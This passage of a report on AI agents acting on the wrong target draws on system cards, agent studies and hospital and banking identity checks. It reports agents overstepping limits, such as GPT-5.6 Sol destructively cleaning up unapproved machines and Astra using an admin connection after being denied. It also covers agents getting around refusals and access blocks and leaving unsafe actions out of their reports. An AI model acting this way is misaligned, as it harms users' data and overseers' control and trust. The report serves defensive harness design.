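| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 runs. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in all six settings, but their figures support this for only four. The reductions for the customer task at low and medium fault levels narrowly miss the usual threshold. The comparison also favours the new method because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking and not to use keys. An ordinary agent might sometimes check without being told to.

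With high faults, the share of customer tasks that ended in the right state rose from 64% to 100%. Some of those runs still contained a duplicate, which a company would miss if it checked only the final state.

The check appears to matter more than the retry. In a separate test on the customer task, agents that retried immediately succeeded about 58% of the time. Those that checked first and then retried if necessary succeeded about 72% of the time, and those that checked but never retried about 80%. The gap between the last two may be due to chance, but a retry adds another step that can go wrong.

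The check can be wrong if it reads a copy of the data that has not yet been updated. It also has to cover the whole result. An invoice record may exist but lack the amount, so checking only that the record exists would miss a half-finished action.

### When an outside service offers none of these

Many services offer no version numbers, transactions or idempotency keys. Web pages are a common example, since a browser agent has no standard way to freeze the page while it decides where to click. Jiang and colleagues tested 10 open-source browser agents and found that acting on pages that had changed was a widespread problem.

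Their remedy watches the page while the agent plans. Just before the click, it looks for changes that could affect the action, and if there are any, it cancels the click and tells the user. This shortens the gap between check and click from seconds to around a tenth of a second. If relevant changes come at random, once a minute on average, shortening the gap from five seconds to a tenth of a second cuts the chance of one falling in it from about 8% to about 0.2%. An attacker who controls the page can still time a change to fall in the remaining gap, and Zheng and colleagues' result for separate checks shows what happens then.

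The harness can add some protection without the service's help. It can save a copy of a record before changing it, then read it again afterwards to check whether the right record changed. It can make the company's own agents take turns, although this does not stop outsiders from changing the data. It can also hold an outgoing email for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it.

Some changes to a target can't be detected from outside. If a customer's company reassigns a former employee's email address to a new employee, the address still accepts mail and has no version number to compare. An agent that confirmed the address before the change will send the next contract to the wrong person.

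## What agents do when a check fails

When a check blocks an action, the agent still has a task to finish. It may correct the call, ask the user, report the problem or try a different target. So even if the check stops the first action before it does any harm, the agent may act on the wrong target a few seconds later.

### The three virtual machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work. A user gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which OpenAI calls machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them in the namespace it searched, a part of the system with its own set of names. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed active processes and removed worktrees by force. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.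 OpenAI calls this "destructive cleanup" and does not report that Sol deleted the machines themselves.

When the search for the three names failed, nobody had lost anything. An existence check on the next step would not have helped, because machines 5, 6 and 7 existed.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to overeagerness and to the model reading instructions permissively, treating an action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. The user had not told Sol to leave machine 5 alone. OpenAI also suspects that Sol is more persistent than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at the highest reasoning settings. Instructions that stress persistence can make the problem worse.

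To compare the two models, OpenAI had each one write the next turn in conversations from its employees' coding work, while software simulated the results of any tool calls. A monitoring model graded the turns. Sol more often took "severity 3" actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a similar increase in real use inside the company, but describes the absolute rates as low.

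### Later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with a model released two months later. Several tests show what the models do after something blocks them or when they have a chance to do damage.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal from a safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Took a destructive action in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
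| Severity 3 flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |

The first two rows come from runs at the highest reasoning setting. The office tasks deliberately included ambiguous instructions and similar items, and for these figures the agents worked without their usual rules on when to ask for approval.

Astra still worked around some refusals. In one simulated task, a user asked it to add fake users to a workspace for testing. When the normal method denied it access, Astra used an administrative connection to add them directly to the database.

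*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's advantage is much smaller in realistic settings than in some specialised tests. The coding simulation fits this pattern, since flags fell by only about half. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, although excluding such tasks did not narrow the gap in flags. Later that month, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that OpenAI was withholding a newer model because it had gone beyond the scope of its tasks.

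### Responses to missing files and other errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to ordinary errors. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and made something go wrong each time. The 2,000 runs covered five agent systems and nine models, and involved no attacker.

In 1,297 runs (64.9%), the agent did something that the grader rated as unsafe at medium or high severity, such as searching through unrelated files, trying to get around access controls or preparing to contact strangers. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully.

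| What went wrong | Runs | Share with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A website refused repeated requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| A file required higher privileges | 180 | 89.4% |
| A file did not exist | 180 | 80.6% |
| The agent lacked permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
| A link was dead | 840 | 69.5% |
| A page lacked some of the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| A script needed a missing package | 180 | 10.6% |

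The table leaves out a smaller trial of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, in which 53 of 80 runs contained unsafe behaviour.

GPT-5 accounted for 72 of the missing-file runs. It read local material outside the task in 53 of them and revealed private information in 29. In 22, it contacted somebody or took steps towards doing so, using a tool that only simulated sending email. This happened in 15 of 18 runs in one harness but only 1 of 18 in each of two others.

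The rate may be low for missing packages because the user in those tasks asked whether a script had run successfully, so "No, a package is missing" was a complete answer. An agent asked to summarise a missing file can only report that it failed, so it may look harder for another way to produce a summary.

Some agents replaced the missing target with something else. In one run, a link to a data file was dead, so the agent tried a cached copy and received a Google search page. It read the page's code as a table with 18 rows, analysed it and reported success.

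Jha and colleagues put an error in every run behind the 64.9% figure, so it does not show how often agents behave this way in everyday use. The errors do seem to cause the behaviour, since 406 successful runs without them contained only one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones.

The counts are approximate because a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the runs. In a sample of 260, experts agreed with 96.5% of its labels for the kind of behaviour and 89.2% of its severity ratings. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 150 of the runs that GPT-5.4 mini had marked as unsafe, it marked only 82% of them as unsafe.

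### Mistakes that agents can repair

Coding agents respond much better when the problem is a wrong path or name. *StateMirror* looks up what a call depends on before the call runs and returns a warning that describes any mismatch. Agents given these warnings for 100 flagged calls corrected 95 of them. They fixed all 27 file errors, 44 of 48 import errors and 24 of 25 errors involving names inside packages. Seven of the 95 corrections introduced a new mismatch.

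In live runs, the agent's first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases (97.8%). The researchers then reran 79 tasks from the point of the first flagged mistake to compare a warning before the call with an ordinary error after it.

| Average per task | Ordinary error | Warning before the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds | −15.8% |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 | −11.8% |
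| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | None |

The warnings saved time but did not help the agent solve more tasks. In this trial, the agent's first replacement action after a warning cleared the mismatch in 73 of 78 cases, but only 66 of those 73 actions also ran without an error.

When an agent mistypes a path, it can usually find the correct one. In one run, an agent tried to run tests from a file that did not exist. After the warning, it inspected the project's tests and switched to the correct test program. If it had opened the wrong file first, it would have lost little and could have tried again.

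A missing deletion target may have no right answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a virtual machine called `build-1` and the agent cannot find it. What it should do depends on why the machine is missing:

| Why the agent cannot find it | What it should do |
|---|---|
| It mistyped the name | Use the name the user wrote |
| It looked in the wrong namespace | Look elsewhere, then confirm that it has the right machine |
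| Somebody has already deleted the machine | Report that there is nothing left to delete |
| The user gave the wrong name | Ask which machine the user meant |

None of these reasons justifies deleting `build-5`. Yet *StateMirror* would probably count the deletion as a successful repair, because it tests whether the new call runs without an error and refers to something that exists. A high repair rate for coding mistakes is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely choose a new target for a deletion.

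### What to put in a failure message

The message that comes back after a failed check is the designer's best chance to influence the agent's next step. "Not found" leaves the agent to guess why. A more useful message for the virtual machine might be:

> The namespace `research` has no machine named `build-1`. The search did not cover other namespaces. Nothing has changed. The user approved deleting only `build-1`, `build-2` and `build-3`. Do not act on any other machine. Tell the user what is missing.

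The message repeats the name exactly as the agent wrote it, so the agent can compare it with the request and spot a copying error. It also includes where the program looked. Sol searched one namespace, and a reminder that there were others might have led it to search them or mention them to the user.

The program should distinguish "does not exist" from "could not check" where it can. Some services return "not found" for items that the caller has no permission to see, so an agent may wrongly report that they are gone. The program's error message should also state what has already changed. If the program has deleted two of three machines before finding that the third is missing, the agent must not start over.

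OpenAI explains that models treat whatever nobody has prohibited as allowed, so stating the limits of the user's permission may matter most. In the tests of Sol, the safety reviewer refused an action and told the agent not to try similar ones, and the agent went against the refusal in only 5% of runs. It went against warnings and errors from the environment in 64% of runs. The two tests used different situations, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

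The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cleaner comparison, which OpenAI includes in Astra's system card. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether internet access was in scope. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the effect could differ in real work.

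### Whether to suggest near matches

A failure message can also list existing names that resemble the missing one, which would help with some coding mistakes. In *StateMirror*'s controlled test, agents failed to repair five of 100 calls. In four of those five, they replaced the missing name with a similar one that did not exist either. A list of the names in the package would have ruled out those guesses. But the agents repaired the other 95 calls, so a list could have improved the result only slightly.

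Similarity can be a poor guide for correcting identifiers. Suppose the user asks for a refund on order 48213 and the agent writes 84213, which does not exist. Five existing orders differ from 84213 by one digit (04213, 14213, 24213, 34213 and 44213), and all of them are wrong. A program that lists similar orders would include the right one only if it also looked for swapped digits, and the list would then have six orders. Searching the user's message for a similar number would be better, because the user wrote only one.

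Suggesting near matches when a check fails can lead an agent to the wrong target. If the virtual machines' real names differed as little as OpenAI's labels do, a list of near matches for machines 1, 2 and 3 would have included machines 5, 6 and 7. The check would then have given substitutes to an agent that was already looking for them. Suggestions can also reveal things the user should not see, such as the names of another customer's files.

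Whether the agent should follow a suggestion or ask first depends on the action. If the top suggestion is right 90% of the time, then under the earlier assumptions, following it without asking loses an average of 6 seconds when opening a document and 5 hours when deleting a folder. Asking takes half a minute, so it is worthwhile only for the deletion.

A program could therefore give near matches to the agent when the agent is only reading, and show them to the user when the action would delete, send or pay for something. The user can then pick the right name or reply that none is right. Neither *StateMirror* nor *Agent Meltdowns* compared messages with and without suggestions, so how large the benefit and the risk are is unknown.

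### When permission to act should end

An agent can ignore a message, so the harness should also limit what the agent can do after a check fails. In OpenAI's case, the user had permitted Sol to clean up three named machines. When Sol could not find them, it had good reason to look further but no permission to clean up anything else.

A harness could enforce this by storing the names the user gave in their own message or approved later, and refusing to delete anything else. An ordinary grounding check would be too weak, because Sol may well have read the names of machines 5, 6 and 7 in a tool result. An agent that wrote `biuld-1` could still correct it to `build-1` without asking. If it found a `build-1` in another namespace, it should ask, since that may be a different machine with the same name.

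This is harder when the user describes the target, as in "delete the test server nobody uses". The harness can store the identifier of the server the user approved, as it would after a dry run. If that server is gone when the deletion runs, the agent may search again, but it needs new approval to delete whatever it finds.

Stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps is simpler but works poorly. Jha and colleagues calculated what such limits would have done in their experiment:

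| Stop after | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful runs without errors cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 steps | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 steps | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 steps | 5.3% | 4.4% |

In the missing-file runs, the unsafe behaviour was mostly agents reading things they had no reason to open, so a limit on deletions would not have prevented most of it either. After a failed lookup, the harness could let the agent search for the missing filename but require approval before it opens files outside the task.

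The harness also has to let the agent stop. Claude Code's goal mode keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal the user has set. In the trial with Claude Opus 4.8, the grader found 52 unsafe behaviours in 40 runs with goal mode and 39 in 40 runs without it. In one run with goal mode, the agent correctly worked out that something was blocking its access to a website, noted this and stopped. Goal mode then prompted it to continue, and it found a way around the block to look for a data file that had never existed.

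## Asking a person to confirm the target: evidence from hospitals, banks and email

Several of the remedies described so far end with a person approving the agent's choice of target, which helps only if that person notices when the target is wrong. Long before AI agents existed, hospitals and banks were measuring whether people notice such mistakes, because a doctor can order a drug for the wrong patient, and a customer can pay the wrong account, without triggering an error.

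### How hospitals count wrong-patient orders

A doctor orders a scan by opening a patient's record on a computer and picking the scan from a list. If the wrong record is open, everything else about the order can still be correct. This is a wrong-entity action because the patient exists and the hospital offers the scan, but the order is for the wrong patient.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found a way to count these mistakes using the ordering system's own data. Their measure, called retract-and-reorder, looks for the following sequence:

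1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within another 10 minutes, that clinician places the order for a different patient.

The researchers asked clinicians about 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 such orders in 2009, or about 1,300 per hospital. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which describes the group's research, gives a rate of 58 per 100,000 orders and says voluntary reports had suggested only about nine a year at an average hospital.

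A newer count gives a similar rate. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,537 wrong-patient events among 21.4 million orders in one health system in 2018, or 54 per 100,000. These made up only 3% of the orders that clinicians cancelled within half an hour. In another 29%, the clinician changed a detail such as the dose but not the patient.

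The measure leaves out mistakes that nobody notices, which are the most likely to cause harm. A warning that reduces the mistakes clinicians catch probably also reduces the ones they miss, but the measure cannot be used to confirm this.

A company could adapt the method to agents by searching its logs for actions that a user cancelled or reversed and that then ran again with the same content but a different target. For example, an employee might recall the launch plan from Alex Kumar and send it to Alex Chen three minutes later. The count would be incomplete, but it would take much less work than asking users about thousands of random actions. The company would have to separate users' corrections from the agent's own retries, and interview some users to find out how many were real mistakes.

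### Clicking a button or typing the identity again

Adelman and colleagues then used the measure to test two ways of confirming the patient. From December 2010 to June 2011, they randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering system:

- The control version had no extra step.
- The alert version displayed the patient's name, gender and age, and the clinician clicked once to continue.
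- The re-entry version blocked the order screen until the clinician typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the alert lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% and re-entry lowered them by 40%. The estimate for the alert is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 28%, compared with 29% to 50% for re-entry.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session, and describes a similar system at another hospital, where clinicians had to type the patient's initials and birth year. Wrong-patient events there fell by 35% over eight weeks. The extra step took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better. Some clinicians told the project team that the prompt made them notice the wrong patient before they typed anything.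 This suggests re-entry works mainly by making people think about who the patient is, and less by rejecting wrong answers.

A forced pause can have a similar effect. Five emergency departments in New York City displayed a message with the patient's full name, birth date and record number, which clinicians could not close for 2.5 seconds (The Hospitalist). Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 (NEJM Journal Watch). The pause took each physician about two minutes a shift, which amounts to 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error avoided.

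Re-entry adds 6.6 seconds per session, or 183 hours over 100,000 sessions. If about 90 of those sessions would otherwise contain a wrong-patient event, a 40% reduction prevents 36 of them, so each prevented event takes about five extra hours. That seems reasonable for drugs and surgery. However, clinicians would have corrected all 36 within minutes, so the value of re-entry depends on how many unnoticed mistakes it also prevents.

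### Making the wrong patient easier to notice

Some changes help clinicians identify the right patient without adding a step. A hospital can display the patient's photograph at the top of the record, or give newborns more distinctive temporary names. Many hospitals used to register babies under names like "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". One intensive care unit added the mother's first name, which gave names like "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson".

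| Change | Type of study | Effect on wrong-patient orders |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph in the record, mainly in emergency care | Comparison of patients with and without photographs, 2.6 million orders | Odds 28% lower, or 43% after adjusting for other differences |
| Photograph in the record, children's hospitals | Comparison of sessions with and without photographs | Odds 40% lower after adjustment |
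| Mother's name in the newborn's name | Before and after, one 50-bed unit | Odds 36% lower |
| Only one record open at a time | Randomised trial, 3,356 clinicians | No significant difference |

The figures for photographs come from *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* and *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024). Patients with photographs may differ from those without in ways the researchers did not measure, but a later randomised trial also found a benefit. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, reports that a photograph in the banner worked about as well as one in a pop-up that required a click. Using both was not significantly better than using the banner alone. Adelman, who led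 the trial, concluded that the pop-up was probably not worth the added alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that appear too often.

The one-record rule shows why such measures need testing. Experts had recommended it because interrupted clinicians sometimes returned to the wrong record. In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), the error rate was 90.7 per 100,000 sessions with the limit and 88.0 when clinicians could open up to four records. The trial may have missed a small benefit, since clinicians in the four-record group had only one record open in two-thirds of their sessions. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that the limit also led some clinicians to get around it by borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. The US safety guide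 that Weatherford and colleagues revised no longer recommends the rule.

### Matching patients across record systems

A doctor may open the right patient's record and still lack some of that patient's information. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* estimates that 5–10% of hospital records are duplicates, mostly because of mistakes at registration. If an allergy is recorded only in the duplicate, confirming the patient's name will not reveal it.

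Records from different hospitals are harder to match. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) reported that match rates between organisations could be as low as 50 or 60%, while the people it interviewed wanted at least 99%. Such rates are hard to compare because the US has no standard definition of a match rate. The *MATCH IT Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from August, notes that the country also has no national strategy for matching patients to their records. According to Digital Health Insights, the bill would set a definition and require certified software to record a minimum set of personal details, to help reach a 99.9% match rate.

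*Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* describes how Epic, a widely used record system, matches patients between two health systems in Los Angeles. The evening before an appointment, Epic requests the patient's records from nearby hospitals that also use it. It compares 12 identifiers, such as exact name, birth date and phone number, and adds a weight for each one that matches. This is a simple version of the scoring described earlier for matching names. Epic links the records only if the total passes a threshold and the match is unique. It then stops querying for that patient between those two institutions, so a false link could last until somebody notices it.

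An agent's user faces the same problem. If the agent asks "Send this to Alex Chen?", the user can correctly answer yes even though the agent has picked Chen's old contractor account or a wrongly merged profile.

### Comparing a payee's name with the account number

UK bank payments go to an account number and a sort code, which identifies the bank or branch. Before banks compared names, a customer who mistyped a digit could pay a stranger even though the payment form contained the right name. Confirmation of Payee, which the regulator first required large banks to introduce in 2019, checks the name before a customer pays someone new. The customer's bank sends the name and account details to the payee's bank, which returns one of four answers. Finastra's *Streamlining Financial Transactions* (2025) describes them as follows:

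| Answer | What the customer learns |
|---|---|
| Match | The name and account type are right |
| Close match | The name is slightly different, and the customer sees the real one |
| No match | The name is wrong, but the customer does not see the real one |
| Unavailable | The bank could not check, for example because the request timed out |

A customer who types "John Smyth" for an account held by "John Smith" sees the correct name and decides whether that is the right person. Showing the name only after a close match protects privacy, because otherwise anyone could find out who owned an account by entering its number with a made-up name. Australia's version also shows the name after a full match, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers*.

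The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) says that UK customers now make more than two million checks a day. It cites figures from Pay.UK, which runs the service, showing a 59% fall in claims for payments to the wrong account since the launch. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, by a member of the team behind the service, explains that the figure measures recovery claims as a share of all payments made through Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers. The figure excludes unreported mistakes and has no comparison group, but the fall is large and the check targets exactly this error.

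The effect on fraud is less clear. Pay.UK also reports that losses from some types of fraud fell by 20–40%, but banks made other changes in the same period. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) found that losses from such scams then fell by about 21%, and that the reimbursement rule was a key reason. The evaluation did not cover name checks.

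A "no match" answer can have several causes. Green and Abbott (2025), in *ScotPayments*, report that about 10% of checks at public bodies in Scotland found no match in 2025. The account did not exist in 12% of those cases, so 1,000 checks would produce about 100 warnings, about 12 of them for nonexistent accounts. The rest include accounts that the service could not check and cases that need investigation. One organisation had no returned payments between August and December 2024, after it began checking all new details.

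One Australian financial institution counted more than 570,000 payments that customers abandoned after a "no match" in Confirmation of Payee's first year, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026). Just over 10,000 of these, about 2%, were to accounts on a list kept by the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange. Some of the others may also have been scams or mistakes, but some were probably correct payments that customers gave up on or made another way.

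The EU has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 2025. RegTech Analyst's *Why hesitating on Verification of Payee could cost banks* (2026) repeats a claim that such checks have reduced fraud by 81% and misdirected payments by 67% in countries such as the Netherlands and the UK. These figures are weak evidence for what the EU's rule will achieve, because both are higher than Pay.UK's and the article is based on an interview with the head of a payments company.

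### Email

Emailing personal data to the wrong recipient is one of the mistakes organisations most often report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The reports probably cover only a small share of these mistakes. In hospitals, a count of similar errors from the logs was about 150 times as high as voluntary reports had suggested.

Email has no equivalent of the payee check. A mail server can reject an address that does not exist, but it does not compare the intended recipient's name with the owner of the mailbox. A company could add such a check for its own agents. If an employee asks an agent to email "Dana Ruiz at Northwind", the harness could look up the address the agent chose in the company's contacts and stop the message if it belongs to somebody else. If the address is not in the contacts, the harness could report that it was unable to check,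 as a bank does.

Many companies show a warning on every email to an outside address. Most of those emails are going to the right person, so employees have little reason to keep reading the warning. It would be more useful if it appeared only when something was unusual, such as a recipient who has never been on a thread with the other recipients.

Mail programs can also delay a message, often for less than a minute, so that the sender can cancel it. The hospital data suggests that this is too short to catch many mistakes. Spector and colleagues found that, of the orders clinicians cancelled within 12 hours, just over half were cancelled in the first 30 minutes. Not all of those orders were mistakes, and people may notice a wrong email faster or slower than a wrong order. An agent could often hold a message for longer, because many of the emails it writes are not urgent.

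The delay works only if somebody looks at the message. A person who writes an email has the recipient's name on the screen and may notice it while pressing "send", but an employee who delegates the email to an agent may never see the address. The agent therefore has to display it when the delay starts.

### What carries over to agents

Re-entry works because the clinician has to recall who the patient is. That memory comes from talking to the patient or reading the notes, so it can differ from the record on the screen. An agent has no separate memory of this kind. If it has chosen `u_3350` and the harness requires the recipient's initials, the agent will look up `u_3350` and answer "AK", which will match the binding even if the binding is wrong.

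Hospital staff sometimes take shortcuts that defeat the check on a patient's identity. Many hospitals print a barcode on each patient's wristband for nurses to scan before giving a drug. Weatherford and colleagues describe staff scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The software accepts the scan even though nobody has checked who is in the bed.

Like the shop's rule that an order must belong to the customer, the payee check works only if the two facts it compares come from different sources. These three cases involve an agent that pays bills:

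- A fraudster sends an invoice with a real supplier's name and the fraudster's own account number. The name and number disagree, so the bank warns the agent.
- The agent picks the wrong Alex from the user's contacts and takes both the name and the account number from that contact. They match, and the payment goes to the wrong person.
- The agent gets a close match that reveals the real name, types that name into the form and tries again. The bank now reports a full match, and the user never hears about the difference.

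The harness should therefore take the payee's name from the user's own message where possible, and show the user any close match before the agent can change the name. If the user wrote only "pay Alex", the bank's answer cannot show which Alex the user meant, so the user has to confirm the full name.

A person can supply the independent evidence the agent lacks. Before the agent deletes a customer's account, the harness could ask the employee to type the customer's name, without showing it to them, and compare the answer with the record the agent chose. The question has to reach the employee through a channel the agent cannot use, because an agent that controls the browser could fill in the box itself.

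### When people approve without looking

Clinicians choose the wrong patient in 58 of every 100,000 orders, so a clinician who clicks "yes" on every alert is right about 1,700 times for each time the click is wrong. This gives clinicians a strong incentive to click without reading, which may explain why the alert in Adelman's trial reduced errors less than half as much as re-entry did.

Agents create the same incentive, and it grows as they improve. Gaubert, who lost 29 worktrees, had approved the agent's suggestion without looking closely. If an agent proposes 1,000 deletions and 10 have the wrong target, then at the rates the trial suggests, a one-click confirmation would stop one or two of those 10 and re-entry would stop four. Users could catch fewer mistakes than the clinicians, who had often seen the patient themselves, or more if they know that the agent makes mistakes.

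A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a user who reads every request carefully will approve 95% of them. A company could test how closely users look by occasionally inserting a request with an obviously wrong target, which the harness would never carry out, and counting how many people approve it.

People seem to look more closely when a warning is specific. Australian bank customers spend about three times as long on a "no match" result as on a "match". Hospitals in Chicago and New York tested alerts that compare a drug with the patient's recorded medical problems. An order for a diabetes drug might raise an alert if the record did not mention diabetes. AHRQ (2022) reports that cases in which a clinician abandoned an order and then entered it for a different patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. This suggests the alerts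 helped clinicians notice that they had the wrong patient before they placed the order.

An agent's harness could use the same idea and ask for confirmation when a launch plan is addressed to somebody outside the launch team. Some of these questions will be false alarms, so the earlier rule for weighing a question against a mistake still applies. The harness could approve harmless actions automatically, show the target without interrupting the user for most others, and ask the user to re-enter the target only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

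### What a confirmation should display

Suppose the agent is about to send the launch plan to Alex Kumar. A request such as "Allow `send_email`?" gives the employee nothing to check. The agent's own summary is not enough either, because the agent may write "Sending the plan to Alex Chen" while its call contains `u_3350`. The harness should therefore look up every identifier in the call and fill in the details from the system of record. The result might look like this:

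> **Send email to Alex Kumar, customer success**
> Attachment: Launch plan, last edited yesterday
> You wrote: "email Alex the launch document"
> Also found: Alex Chen, launch team
> Send / Choose Alex Chen / Someone else / Cancel

The recipient's name comes first because the employee most needs to check it. The team matters as much as the surname, since an employee who thinks only of "Alex" might read past "Kumar". As with the newborns' names, the aim is to make similar targets look different. A photograph could help distinguish colleagues, and the folder name could help distinguish files.

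Quoting the employee's request makes the agent's interpretation easier to spot. "Email Alex" doesn't mention customer success, and the second name shows that the agent had to choose. The revised US safety guide similarly recommends warning clinicians when a search returns several patients with the same or similar names. If there are many candidates, the harness can show the closest few and the number of others.

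For deletions and payments, the screen also needs to show the consequences. A request to delete a volume should show whether the volume is in production, how much data it holds, when somebody last used it and whether the deletion is reversible. A payment request should include the result of the bank's name check. If an action affects many items, the total should be prominent, because a long list may run off the screen.

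When the harness cannot determine a detail about the target, the confirmation should list that detail as unknown. A line reading "Environment: unknown" would have been a useful warning before the PocketOS deletion. If the line had been left out or filled in by the agent, the confirmation would have looked complete while hiding or repeating the agent's guess about staging.
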